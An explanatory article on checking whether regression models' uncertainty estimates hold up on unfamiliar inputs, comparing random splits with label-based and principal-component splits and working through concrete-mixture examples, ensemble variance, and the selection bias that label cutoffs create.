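# Interpolation and extrapolation tests of uncertainty estimates using label-based and principal-component data splits

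## Why does a random test set not show whether uncertainty estimates can be trusted?

Interpolation and extrapolation tests check whether a machine-learning model's uncertainty estimates still hold for inputs unlike its training data. They apply to regression models that predict a number and estimate how far off each prediction may be. The tester sorts an existing dataset, holds out one unbroken stretch of it, and trains the model on the rest. Standard practice is to hold out a random sample, which can miss problems that sorted splits are meant to reveal.

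For example, concrete producers now replace part of the cement with by-products such as fly ash and slag, and it is hard to work out from first principles how the strength depends on the proportions and age of the mix. Baten, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *BOxCrete*, trained a model on 533 strength measurements from 123 mixtures. It predicts the strength of any mixture at any age, with a band of two standard deviations on either side. They tested it on 12 mixtures picked at random and kept out of training, and repeated the test with five such picks. The typical error was 0.69 ksi (about 4.8 MPa), in a dataset whose strengths run from under 1 to 16 ksi. The bands narrowed as the training set grew.

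Suppose an engineer enters a much wetter mixture, with a water-to-binder ratio of 0.7, when the ratios in the dataset run from 0.20 to 0.50. The prediction may well be poor, which is acceptable if the band widens to match the larger error. But the random tests used only mixtures from the same dataset as the training mixtures, so the good result doesn't show whether the band is wide enough at 0.7. Baten and colleagues warn that the model may not work well on materials that differ from those in its training set.

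Errors do grow in such cases. In *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) assembled 8,979 strength records and tested their models on a random 80/20 split. They also trained models only on plain cement and two-part blends, then tested them on three- and four-part blends. Accuracy was substantially worse on the unseen blends, where the typical error of their best model, given the basic mixture data, stayed above 14 MPa even with the full training set. They compared only errors, whereas sorted splits also test whether the stated uncertainty grows with the errors.

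### Predictions with a spread

A regression model with uncertainty returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each input. The true value y is usually assumed to follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with these parameters. If so, about 68% of true values should fall within one σ of the prediction and about 95% within two. Calibration is how closely these expected shares match the observed ones. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes checking calibration by choosing a confidence level, building the matching interval around each prediction, and counting how many true values fall inside. The model is overconfident if fewer values fall inside than the confidence level implies, and underconfident if more do. Overconfidence is more dangerous because it gives a false sense of security.

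Calibration describes a set of predictions, though, not individual ones. A model that assigns the same σ to every input can reach 68% coverage overall even if its bands are too narrow for the hard cases and too wide for the easy ones. A model that is well calibrated on one set may also be poorly calibrated on another.

### Noise and missing knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. One is noise in the data, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of measuring a table several times with a ruler and getting different readings. Similarly, concrete specimens from the same batch break at slightly different loads. More data of the same kind does not remove this scatter, but a better description of the inputs sometimes can, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes. For example, two concrete mixtures that look identical in a table of proportions may contain chemically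 different cements, and adding a column for cement chemistry makes some of the apparent noise predictable.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model. It should be low where training points are dense and high where they are sparse or absent, including in gaps between well-covered regions. Textbooks often define it as the uncertainty that more data removes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a small example to prove that this definition is too loose. Inputs come in two types, and all the training data are of the first type, where the labels are coin flips. At the second type, the label equals a hidden bit that has no influence on the first type. A single second-type observation reveals this bit. Uncertainty about it is therefore a lack of knowledge, but no amount of first-type data reduces it.

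Real datasets are seldom so cleanly divided. In the concrete study by Li and colleagues, adding records of simple blends improved predictions for complex ones, but adding records of complex blends helped far more. With chemical data among the inputs, about 50 complex-blend records brought the typical error down to 10 MPa. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) treats uncertainty from unobserved regions as a separate source, which can stay large even with infinitely many training observations. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes it as uncertainty about a model's "domain of validity". This component should widen the band for the engineer's wet mixture.

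### How models arrive at σ

A parametric uncertainty network has two outputs, μ and σ², and learns both by maximising the likelihood of the training data, which contain no labels for σ. The training loss is the squared error divided by σ², plus a term that grows with σ, so training raises σ wherever the errors stay large. The network therefore learns the noise level of the region it trained on, and there is no reason to expect that estimate to hold in other regions.

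Monte Carlo (MC) dropout makes many predictions, each with a new random selection of neurons switched off. The spread of these predictions gives σ, usually with a constant added for noise.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, that share a design and a training set but start from different random weights. If each member m returns its own μₘ and σₘ, the combined variance is

σ² = average of the σₘ² + variance of the μₘ.

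The first term estimates the aleatoric part. The second measures how much the members disagree and estimates the epistemic part.

In a Bayesian neural network, the weights have probability distributions instead of fixed values, and training updates those distributions using the data. The exact result, called the posterior, is infeasible to compute for networks of useful size, so practitioners approximate it. The mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent of each other. For the Laplace approximation, practitioners first train an ordinary network, then fit a Gaussian whose width is determined by the curvature of the posterior around the trained weights.

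A Gaussian process has no weights and places a distribution directly on functions. Its kernel specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs correlate. This correlation typically weakens as the inputs get farther apart, so σ is small near the training points and grows with distance from them. *BOxCrete* uses a Gaussian process, so its band would widen for the wet mixture, but how much depends on kernel settings learned from drier mixtures.

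Neural networks have no such built-in behaviour. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained a ten-member ensemble on an artificial regression task with clusters of training points, and its uncertainty collapsed in the empty space between the clusters. Ensemble members can agree for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Young shows that, in two idealised training regimes, disagreement between members reflects the training procedure (in one regime, the size of the random starting weights) rather than the true epistemic uncertainty. It is debatable how closely ensembles used in practice resemble either regime, but the result is a reason to test their uncertainty estimates.

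### What a random split leaves out

A random split draws training and test points from the same distribution, so a test point typically lies about as close to the training set as the training points lie to one another. In a sparse table with many columns, that distance may be large in absolute terms, but the test points still come from the same regions as the training data. A random test set therefore barely tests the epistemic part of σ.

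Suppose five networks predict the strength of a familiar mixture as 39, 40, 40, 40 and 41 MPa, each with a σ of 4. The average variance is 16 and the variance of the means, which is the epistemic term, is 0.4, so the combined σ is 4.05. Without the epistemic term, σ would be 4.00, a difference that no practical test would detect. For an unfamiliar mixture, the same networks might predict 25, 32, 40, 48 and 55 MPa. The epistemic term is then about 116 and the combined σ is 11.5, but without that term σ would still be 4. A random test set consists almost entirely of familiar mixtures, so it can barely distinguish a model with a sound epistemic estimate from a model with none.

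A random test set contains few isolated points because they are rare in the data. If 10 of 1,000 test points are isolated and the model misses all 10 by more than σ, the share within one σ drops from 68.3% to 67.6%. This drop is smaller than the variation of about 1.5 percentage points that chance alone causes between test sets of this size.

Mean-field Bayesian networks often beat ensembles on the UCI datasets, small public tables of measurements long used as regression benchmarks. Yet they did poorly at sequential decision tasks, in which a program has to identify where its predictions are unreliable in order to choose what to try next. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) attributes part of this discrepancy to the benchmark. The test sets are uniform random subsamples of the full data, which the paper says makes the benchmark "not suitable"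 for judging uncertainty between separated clusters of observations. When Foong, Li and colleagues withheld a middle region instead, the mean-field method failed badly on some of the datasets where it had scored well.

The same problem affects model development. Developers commonly choose between methods, and tune each method's settings, by negative log-likelihood (NLL) on a validation set from the training domain. NLL is a score that rises with both error and misplaced confidence, so lower is better. de Mathelin and colleagues object that this practice ignores epistemic uncertainty outside the training domain. In their one-dimensional regression example, four models give almost the same uncertainty inside the training region, and so have similar validation scores, but their uncertainty differs greatly outside it. A developer who chose by validation score would in effect be choosing at random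 how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. They also argue that selection on held-out data helps make ensembles and Bayesian networks overconfident, because it confines them to a narrow range of the solutions that fit the data. The toy example does not by itself establish this stronger claim.

Evidence from real data supports this. *Wasserstein Dropout* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2020) compared nine methods on 14 regression datasets, first with random test sets and then with sorted splits. On the random test sets, MC dropout and an ensemble of parametric uncertainty networks had similar average NLLs of 0.19 and 0.31. On the sorted splits, the average was 2.3 for MC dropout and 1,448 for the ensemble. A few extreme failures account for much of that gap, since the two methods' medians stayed close together. But users of σ need to know about occasional extreme overconfidence, and the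 random test sets gave little sign of it.

Random splits do expose some bad uncertainty estimates. In the same study, single parametric networks averaged an NLL above ten million without any shift in the data, because NLL has no upper limit and a few extremely small values of σ are enough to inflate the average. A random split is also the right test of whether a model has learned the noise level in data similar to its training data. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of testing practice, warns that random splits can give optimistic results and represent real use poorly, and concludes that the split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

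A laboratory can measure noise by repeating an experiment, but Valdenegro-Toro points out that epistemic uncertainty is a property of the model and has no ground-truth labels. Researchers therefore test it indirectly, by checking whether the estimated uncertainty σ is higher on data from a different source than the training data, or whether it identifies the examples most worth labelling next. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared such tasks on an image-classification dataset and found that the best method depended on the task.

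Instead of a random sample, the tester can withhold a contiguous segment of the data after sorting the records by some quantity, such as the value to be predicted or the position along the main direction of variation in the inputs. The model is then trained on the rest. If the segment comes from the middle, the model has to interpolate across the gap, and if it comes from an end, the model has to extrapolate beyond the range it was trained on. Either way, the test points are unfamiliar in at least one respect, but they still have the same columns and measured values of y. The tester can therefore compare σ with the actual errors to check both whether it rises and whether it rises enough.

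## How are label-based and principal-component splits made?

Two decisions define a sorted split: what to sort the data by, and which stretch to withhold. Sicking and colleagues sort each dataset in two ways, by the label (the value to predict) and by a summary of the inputs, and withhold each stretch in turn. The procedure is as follows:

1. Standardise every column, so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
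2. Compute one number for each data point. In a label-based split, this number is the label y. In a PCA split, it is v·(x − x̄), the position of the inputs x along the first principal component v, where x̄ is the average of all inputs.
3. Sort the points by this number.
4. Cut the sorted list into equal chunks, for example ten.
5. Train a model on all the chunks except one.
6. Test the model on the remaining chunk, then repeat steps 5 and 6 with a new model for each of the other chunks.

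With ten chunks, the two outer chunks are used for extrapolation tests and the eight inner chunks for interpolation tests. Each way of sorting therefore requires ten models per uncertainty method, and every point is tested exactly once.

The projection in step 2 serves only to split the data, and the models never receive it as an input. If they did, an outer test chunk would lie entirely outside the training range on that input, which could make the shift easier to detect than from the original features.

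### The first principal component

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in the data and ranks them by how much the data points vary along each. If C is the covariance matrix of the inputs and v is a vector of length 1, the variance of the points along v is vᵀCv. The first principal component is the v that maximizes this variance. It is the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is the variance along it. Dividing this eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the component's share of the total variance.

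Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels. In a table of concrete mixtures, for instance, the first component might run from mixtures with a lot of cement and little slag to mixtures with little cement and a lot of slag, regardless of their strength, which is the label.

The sign of the direction is arbitrary, because if v maximises the variance, so does −v. Different software may return either. Changing the sign reverses the sorted list, so the "top" chunk becomes the "bottom" one. This matters only when a protocol tests one end of the list rather than both.

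### An example with ten points

Suppose ten concrete mixtures each have two standardised features and a measured strength. The table lists them by their position on the first principal component.

| Mixture | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Position on first component | Strength (MPa) | Rank by strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −2.0 | −2.12 | 28 | 2 |
| B | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.41 | 22 | 1 |
| C | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.06 | 35 | 4 |
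| D | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.71 | 31 | 3 |
| E | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.35 | 44 | 7 |
| F | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 37 | 5 |
| G | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.71 | 40 | 6 |
| H | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.06 | 58 | 10 |
| I | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 47 | 8 |
| J | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.47 | 52 | 9 |

Both features have mean 0 and variance 1. The average of their products is 0.8, which is their correlation. A direction at angle θ to the first feature's axis is v = (cos θ, sin θ), and the variance along it is

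vᵀCv = cos²θ + sin²θ + 2 × 0.8 × cos θ sin θ = 1 + 0.8 sin 2θ.

The variance is largest at 45 degrees, where v = (1, 1)/√2 and the variance is 1.8. The perpendicular direction has a variance of 0.2, so the first component accounts for 90% of the total variance of 2. A mixture's position along the first component is the sum of its two features divided by √2. For J, this is (1.5 + 2.0)/√2 = 2.47.

With ten points and ten chunks, each chunk holds one mixture. The two ways of sorting produce these test sets:

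| | Extrapolation tests (outer chunks) | Interpolation tests (inner chunks) |
|---|---|---|
| PCA split | A; J | B; C; D; E; F; G; H; I |
| Label-based split | B; H | A; D; C; F; G; E; I; J |

Mixture J is an extrapolation test in the PCA split because its second feature is 2.0 and no other mixture exceeds 1.0. In the label-based split, J is an interpolation test, because the training set still contains a weaker mixture at 47 MPa and a stronger one at 58 MPa. Mixture H is an extrapolation test in the label-based split because it is the strongest mixture. In the PCA split it is an interpolation test, since its inputs lie exactly halfway between those of G and I.

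### Five chunks or ten?

Sicking and colleagues mention ten chunks only as an example. They used ten-fold cross-validation for the six smallest of their 14 benchmark datasets and five-fold for the other eight, which suggests that the larger datasets had only five chunks. Their analysis of extreme errors supports this, because it reports 110 models per method for each type of split, trained on 15 datasets, some of them artificial. Seven ten-fold datasets and eight five-fold ones give 7 × 10 + 8 × 5 = 110 models, while testing ten chunks on every dataset would have taken 150. Five chunks is the simpler reading, though they could have cut ten and tested only five of them.

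If so, the protocol differed between small and large datasets. Each test withheld a tenth of the data on the small datasets, where eight of the ten chunks were inner, and a fifth on the large ones, where three of the five were inner. Chunks ranged from about 31 rows in yacht, the smallest dataset (308 rows), to about 103,000 in year, the largest (515,345 rows). A companion paper, *A Novel Regression Loss for Non-Parametric Uncertainty Optimization* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2021), describes the same splits and the same division into ten-fold and five-fold datasets for 13 of the 14 datasets.

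### Related splits

Sun, Zhang and colleagues had already used sorted splits in *Differentiable Compositional Kernel Learning for Gaussian Processes* (2018) to test whether a new type of kernel had captured structure that continues beyond the training data. They sorted eight UCI datasets along the first principal component and withheld the top fifteenth and the bottom fifteenth together as one test set. They describe ordinary random splits as measuring interpolation, whereas Sicking and colleagues later used the word only for tests on a withheld inner chunk.

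Foong and colleagues made "gap splits" by sorting the rows by one input feature at a time and withholding the middle third. A dataset with eight features yields eight gap splits, each with its own training and test set. Sicking and colleagues cite this work as an example of a split comparable to their label-based one. Both methods sort by a single existing column instead of a combined direction, but the comparison is loose because a gap split always sorts by an input rather than the label. A gap split is closer to the interpolation half of a PCA split.

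Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020) provide a better precedent for the label-based extrapolation test in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*. They withheld the points with the top 5% of labels in nine UCI datasets and trained on only 40% of each dataset to imitate a shortage of data. They also applied the idea to inputs for which a principal component would be hard to interpret. They withheld the 10% of short DNA sequences to which proteins bound most strongly, and the photographs of the oldest 10% of people in a set labelled by age. A label-based split needs only labels, so it works for any type of input. Sicking and colleagues cite neither this paper nor the one by Sun and colleagues, so they may have arrived at similar splits independently.

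de Mathelin and colleagues withheld much more. They divided eight UCI datasets at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the first principal component. Their interpolation test withholds the middle half of the data, and their extrapolation test withholds the two outer quarters. They also set aside a tenth of the remaining data as an ordinary test set and a twentieth of what was left for validation, so the model trains on about 43% of the rows.

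The method is still in use. Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, tested a system that chooses which materials experiments to run next. For a dataset on formate oxidation, a chemical reaction, they started with the 214 candidates up to the 70th percentile of the first principal component and withheld the 92 above it. For a second dataset, on catalysts for producing oxygen, they split by cobalt level instead, starting with the 406 candidates at levels 1 to 3 and withholding the 56 at levels 4 to 7. The system then selected the withheld candidates in four batches and updated its models after each one, so only the first batch tests models trained without data from beyond the boundary.

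| Study | Sorted by | Withheld | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | First principal component | Top and bottom fifteenth, together | Extrapolation |
| Foong and colleagues | Each input feature in turn | Middle third | Interpolation |
| Jain and colleagues | Label | Top 5% (top 10% for DNA and ages) | Extrapolation |
| Sicking and colleagues | First principal component; label | Each chunk in turn | Both |
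| de Mathelin and colleagues | First principal component | Middle half; both outer quarters | Both |
| Feng and colleagues | First principal component; cobalt level | Above the 70th percentile; levels 4 to 7 | Extrapolation |

### Choices that change the test

The amount of data withheld affects interpolation tests far more than extrapolation tests. If positions along the component follow a normal distribution, withholding one inner chunk out of ten leaves the average test point only about 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations from the nearest edge of the gap, because points are crowded in the middle. That distance rises to 0.22 for the middle third and 0.35 for the middle half. When the outer end is withheld, the average test point lies 0.44 standard deviations beyond the edge for the top fifteenth, 0.47 for the top tenth and 0.63 for the top 30%. A ten-chunk split and a middle-half split therefore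 test interpolation across gaps of very different sizes, though both are called interpolation tests.

Small chunks also make the scores noisy. With 31 test points, as in the yacht dataset, chance alone shifts the share of true values within one σ by about 8 percentage points. Averaging over chunks reduces this noise, but each dataset has only two outer chunks.

"Equal" chunks can mean an equal number of points or an equal range of values. Sicking and colleagues refer to "equally large chunks", which suggests equal numbers. But they illustrate extrapolation with labels that run from 0 to 1 and a test set of labels above 0.9. That test set covers a tenth of the range, but it may not contain a tenth of the points unless the labels are spread evenly. In the ten-mixture example, strengths run from 22 to 58 MPa, so ten equal ranges would each be 3.6 MPa wide. The seventh range would contain two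 mixtures (E and I) and the eighth would contain none. Equal numbers avoid empty test sets, but the gaps vary in width.

#### One end or both

Sun and colleagues withhold both ends at once, so a good result at one end can mask a failure at the other. Sicking and colleagues train a separate model for each withheld end, and each model's training data still include the opposite end. Jain and colleagues test only the top end. When the data are sorted by label, this test resembles a search for values higher than any found so far. They simulated such searches on the DNA data, starting from sequences in the bottom 90% for binding strength.

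The top of a principal component has no such meaning, because the component's sign is arbitrary. If the software used by Feng and colleagues had returned −v, withholding everything above the 70th percentile would have removed the opposite end of the data. A tester who withholds one end of a component should therefore report which features increase towards that end.

#### Feature scaling

PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, and variance depends on units. If the tester skips standardisation and records the first feature of the ten mixtures in units ten times smaller, its values become ten times larger. The first component is then roughly (0.997, 0.080), almost the same as feature 1 alone, and its share of the variance rises from 90% to 99.6%. The lowest mixture on the component is now B instead of A, so the change of units has changed the extrapolation test. The larger share of the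 variance does not make this a better split, because it also comes from the choice of units.

Sicking and colleagues standardise the inputs and labels of every dataset, but in describing the split they do not say whether they compute the principal component before or after this step. Label-based splits with equal numbers of points do not depend on the label's scale, because changing its units or taking its logarithm leaves the points in the same order.

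The choice of label can still affect which rows fall in the outer chunks. The energy and naval datasets each contain more than one quantity to predict, and Sicking and colleagues keep only the cooling load for the energy dataset and a turbine measurement for the naval dataset.

#### Categorical features

PCA works only on numerical data, and categories have no natural numerical values. Sicking and colleagues omit the sex column from the abalone dataset, which describes shellfish. Coding the column's values (male, female and infant) as 1, 2 and 3 would give them an order and spacing they don't have.

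A tester could instead give each category its own column of zeros and ones. This removes the false order but can give rare categories extreme values. If 1% of the rows belong to a category, standardising its column gives those rows a value of almost 10 and all the others about −0.1. If the component gives this column much weight, an outer chunk may consist largely of that category. The split then tests the model on an unfamiliar category, which may be useful, rather than on the far end of a continuous range. The simplest solution is to compute the component from the numerical columns and keep the categories as model inputs.

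#### Tied labels

Sorting by label works poorly when many points share the same label. The red-wine dataset has 1,599 wines with whole-number quality scores. Of these, 681 score 5, 638 score 6, and only 18 have the top score of 8. If the tester divides the sorted wines into ten chunks of about 160, six of the eight inner chunks contain only fives or only sixes. Withholding one of these six leaves no gap in the training labels, because hundreds of wines with the same score remain in the training set. File order or the tie-breaking rule then determines which of the tied wines the tester withholds. If that order is random, these "interpolation" tests are close to random tests on wines of a single score.

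The top chunk has a milder form of the problem. It contains all 18 eights and 141 of the 199 sevens. The other 58 sevens remain in training, so only the eights lie beyond the training range. Ties also make an exact 5% cut impossible if every withheld label must exceed every training label, as Jain and colleagues describe. Withholding only the eights removes 1.1% of the wines, and withholding the sevens too removes 13.6%.

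A tester can move each boundary to the nearest change in label, which keeps tied points together but makes the chunks unequal. When the labels have as few distinct values as in the wine data, withholding one whole score at a time would be clearer. Ties can also occur in PCA splits when several rows have identical inputs, such as when a laboratory tests the same concrete mixture more than once. The tester should keep these rows in the same chunk, or the model will train on points with the same inputs as its test points.

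#### Which rows define the component

The ten-chunk procedure has to compute the component from the whole dataset, including rows that later become test points, because the data must be sorted before they can be divided into chunks. An unusual point can therefore influence the direction along which it is later judged unusual. In the example, removing mixture J would change the first component's angle from 45 to 39 degrees but leave the order of the mixtures the same. This influence is harmless for the models because they never receive the component.

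Standardisation needs more care, because the models do receive the standardised values. If the tester computes the mean and standard deviation from all the rows, the training data carry some information about where the test chunk lies. The tester can avoid this by standardising once for the sort, then returning to the original values and standardising again using only the training rows. In the example, this changes the second feature of J from 2.0 to 2.8. A model in use would receive its inputs in this form, since nobody can include future data in the average. Feng and colleagues fit every preprocessing step in their prediction benchmarks on the training rows alone.

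The tester must also decide where the validation data come from. Sun and colleagues apply the PCA split again within the training set and use its outer fifteenths to choose a setting for one of their kernels that extrapolates well. They then retrain that kernel on all the training data. Foong and colleagues, Jain and colleagues, and de Mathelin and colleagues take validation data from what is left after they withhold the test stretch. Their tests are stricter in this respect, because the developer cannot tune for extrapolation before the final test.

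## What kind of distribution shift does each split create?

A PCA split changes which inputs appear in the training data but not the relation between inputs and labels, while a label-based split changes both. A model can therefore learn its training data perfectly and still look overconfident on a label-based split.

Write p(y|x) for the distribution of the label at a given input, such as the strengths a laboratory would measure if it broke many specimens of the same concrete mixture. Among the rows that stay in the training set, Bayes' rule gives

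p(y|x, kept) = p(y|x) × P(kept|x, y) / P(kept|x).

A PCA split keeps or withholds each row according to its position on the component, which depends only on x. The training rows and the withheld rows therefore have the same p(y|x), and only the distribution of the inputs, p(x), differs. Statisticians call this covariate shift and have reweighting methods for milder cases of it.

In a label-based split that keeps labels below a cutoff c for training, P(kept|x, y) is 1 when y is below c and 0 when it is above. The training distribution of y at a given x is therefore the original distribution cut off at c. The split doesn't change p(x|y) for the labels it keeps. For example, if the cutoff is above 40 MPa, the 40 MPa concrete mixtures in the training set have the same distribution of recipes as those in the full dataset.

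### The same relation in an unfamiliar region

Covariate shift can still be severe. Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, built an artificial example with the formula

y = x³ + 20 exp(−x²) sin(10x) + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The training inputs lie between −4 and −2 and between 2 and 4. There the wavy second term never exceeds 0.4, so the noise hides it. Near x = 0 it swings by almost 20 in each direction. One formula holds throughout, but nobody could infer the waves from the training data.

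We can reasonably expect a larger σ in that gap because the points there have unfamiliar values of x, which the model receives as input. In a label-based split, a withheld row can have an ordinary input, so x may not indicate that σ should be larger.

The cancellation in Bayes' rule holds only if rows are withheld based entirely on inputs that the model receives. Suppose a tester computes the principal component from a table that includes curing temperature, then hides that column from the model. The withheld specimens may have cured at higher temperatures, so their strengths may differ from those of training specimens with the same visible recipe. If they do, p(y|x) changes between the training and withheld data, because x includes only the inputs the model receives.

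### What a cutoff on the label does to the training data

Suppose a label is y = x + noise, where x is the average label at an input and the noise is normal with standard deviation s. The tester keeps only labels below c.

At the input x = c, half of the labels fall below c and stay in training, and the tester withholds the other half. The labels at this input are normally distributed with standard deviation s, so the training half has mean c − 0.80s and standard deviation 0.60s, and the withheld half has mean c + 0.80s. The two means are 1.60s apart, about 2.6 times the standard deviation that the model would predict.

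With s = 4 MPa and c = 50 MPa, a model that has perfectly learned its training data predicts 46.8 ± 2.4 MPa for this mixture. The withheld specimens average 53.2 MPa. None of them falls within one σ of the prediction, and only 32% fall within two, compared with 68% and 95% for a calibrated model.

A lack of training data does not explain this failure, because the training set contains half of all the specimens of this mixture. More data of the same kind would only reinforce the prediction of 46.8 ± 2.4, and the members of an ensemble would all make that same prediction.

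For other inputs, let α = (c − x)/s, and let φ and Φ be the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The standard formulas for a truncated normal distribution give:

- training mean = x − s·λ, where λ = φ(α)/Φ(α)
- training variance = s²(1 − αλ − λ²)
- withheld mean = x + s·κ, where κ = φ(α)/(1 − Φ(α))

| Average label at the input | Share withheld | Training mean | Training standard deviation | Withheld mean | Distance between means, in training standard deviations |
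|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c − 2s | 2% | c − 2.06s | 0.94s | c + 0.37s | 2.6 |
| c − s | 16% | c − 1.29s | 0.79s | c + 0.53s | 2.3 |
| c | 50% | c − 0.80s | 0.60s | c + 0.80s | 2.6 |
| c + s | 84% | c − 0.53s | 0.45s | c + 1.29s | 4.1 |
| c + 2s | 98% | c − 0.37s | 0.34s | c + 2.06s | 7.2 |

The training mean stays below c however large x becomes, so the learned curve flattens as it approaches the cutoff. At x = c, its slope is only 0.36 times that of the true relation. A model that continues this flattened curve beyond the training data will predict values that are too low. Few labels remain in training in the last two rows of the table, so there would be some reason for a real model to report epistemic uncertainty there, but little reason in the first three rows.

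Statisticians call this problem selection bias. *In models we trust*, a paper on why large samples and replication may not protect a study from a wrong model, describes a regression in which the chance of entering the sample is related to the error in the outcome. The correct model then needs an extra term, −ρσλ, due to the economist James Heckman, where σ is the standard deviation of the error and ρ is its correlation with the variable that determines selection. In a PCA split ρ is 0, so the term is zero. In a label-based split the outcome itself determines selection, so ρ is 1 and the term becomes the −s·λ in the training mean above.

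The size of the artefact also depends on how a method models noise. A network that learns a separate noise level for each input would predict a standard deviation of 0.60s at x = c. A method that uses the same noise constant for every input, as MC dropout usually does, would estimate something closer to s, because most inputs lie far from the cutoff. The withheld labels would average about 1.6 predicted standard deviations from the predicted mean, compared with 2.6 for the first method. The second method would therefore score better at this input without being any better at detecting unfamiliar data.

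### Even an exact forecast fails on selected outcomes

Truncated training data are only part of the problem, because the tester also picks the withheld labels for being high. Even if a model trained on the full data correctly predicts c ± s at x = c, the withheld labels there average 0.80 standard deviations above its prediction.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with 10,000 simulated observations. Each observation is normally distributed around its own mean with a variance of 2/3, and the means vary with a variance of 1/3. A "perfect" forecaster knows each mean. An "extremist" adds 2.5 to every perfect forecast.

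| Forecast | Mean squared error, all observations | Mean squared error, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

On the highest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster's squared error is more than three times its stated variance, and the extremist scores better. Lerch and colleagues conclude that testers should avoid grouping cases by outcome, which is most misleading when the signal is weak compared with the noise. They show that grouping by forecast avoids the problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) also recommends grouping cases with similar predictions, then comparing the average outcome with the prediction. For example, if an economist gives a 10% chance of a financial crisis in each of many years, a crisis should occur in about 10% of them, whereas a test on only the crisis years would favor a forecaster who always predicts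 a crisis.

The ten-chunk protocol protects against part of this. A model that always predicts too high would do well on the top chunk and badly on the bottom one. But a model whose σ is too large everywhere would score better on both the top and bottom chunks, so the problem could show up only in the inner chunks.

Inner chunks have the opposite bias. Suppose that the labels and the average label at each input are both normally distributed, and that noise accounts for half of the variance in the labels. An exact model's root-mean-square error, which should be 1σ, is then 0.71σ on a middle chunk, so the model looks underconfident, and 1.46σ on the top tenth, so it looks overconfident. Over all ten chunks, the squared errors average to the correct value because each point appears in exactly one chunk.

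Withholding a middle chunk of labels also distorts training but, unlike a cutoff, it increases the spread of the remaining labels at affected inputs. If the chunk is as wide as one noise standard deviation, s, and an input's true mean is at its centre, training includes only that input's labels on either side of the chunk. These have a standard deviation of 1.25s, while every withheld label at that input lies within 0.5s of the true mean. Good coverage on a label-based interpolation test may therefore be partly due to how the split selects labels.

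### Unusual inputs or lucky draws?

A label can be high because the input is unusual or because the noise was large and positive. A primer for stroke researchers, *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, describes the same ambiguity in medicine. Suppose a biomarker and extra physiotherapy are unrelated but both improve recovery. Among patients who recovered well, those without the biomarker are more likely to have had extra therapy, so the two appear related. Likewise, in the top chunk of a label-based split, a row with an ordinary input is more likely to have had large positive noise.

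Mixture H in the ten-mixture example may be such a case. Its strength is 58 MPa, compared with 40 and 47 MPa for the mixtures on either side of it. If noise caused the difference, no model could have predicted it from the recipe.

Under the same normal assumptions, if noise makes up a share q of the variance in the labels, it also accounts for a share q of the amount by which the top labels exceed the average. The mean of the top tenth of labels is 1.75 standard deviations above the overall mean, and this gap divides between the two causes as follows.

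| Noise share of label variance | Excess due to the inputs | Excess due to noise | Typical error of an exact model on the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.58 | 0.18 | 1.11σ |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.46σ |
| 90% | 0.18 | 1.58 | 1.74σ |

Real benchmarks differ widely in how much of the variance in their labels is noise. In Lorsung's *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), the best of nine methods had a typical error of about 4.4 MPa on random test sets from the UCI concrete dataset. Strengths in that dataset have a standard deviation of about 17 MPa, so about 7% of the variance is unexplained. On the red-wine data, the best typical error was 0.57 quality points against a standard deviation of 0.81, which leaves half of the variance unexplained. Some of this error comes from the models, so the noise share may be lower. As a rough guide, a very strong concrete in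 this dataset is mostly the result of its recipe and age, while up to half of a top-scoring wine's advantage comes from things its chemical measurements do not capture.

A fair test depends on how noisy the labels are. When the noise s is small, the top chunk consists mostly of unusual inputs, and the label-based split resembles a PCA split along a direction that affects the label. A tester can then fairly expect σ to grow enough to cover the errors. Truncation still affects inputs near the cutoff, but these make up a small part of the data.

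When labels are very noisy, the chunk with the highest labels consists largely of ordinary inputs whose labels were raised by noise. A model that predicted a larger σ for these inputs would have to do so for most of the dataset, which would be wrong for the rows with average noise. It is fairer to require the predicted distribution to match the full range of labels at each input, including the high ones. Testing this requires training data without a label cutoff and test rows that were not selected by label.

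The noise artefact may also contribute to the extreme errors that Sicking and colleagues measured, which were larger on label-based splits than on PCA splits. A tester could measure its contribution by running the same split on simulated labels with a known noise level and scoring the exact model alongside the trained ones.

### Searching for record values

Label extrapolation is still worth testing when the goal is to find something better than anything measured so far, as in the search for new materials. An engineer who wants a concrete stronger than the current record needs to know which untested recipes might exceed it, and a model whose σ stays small for all of them would give the engineer no reason to try any.

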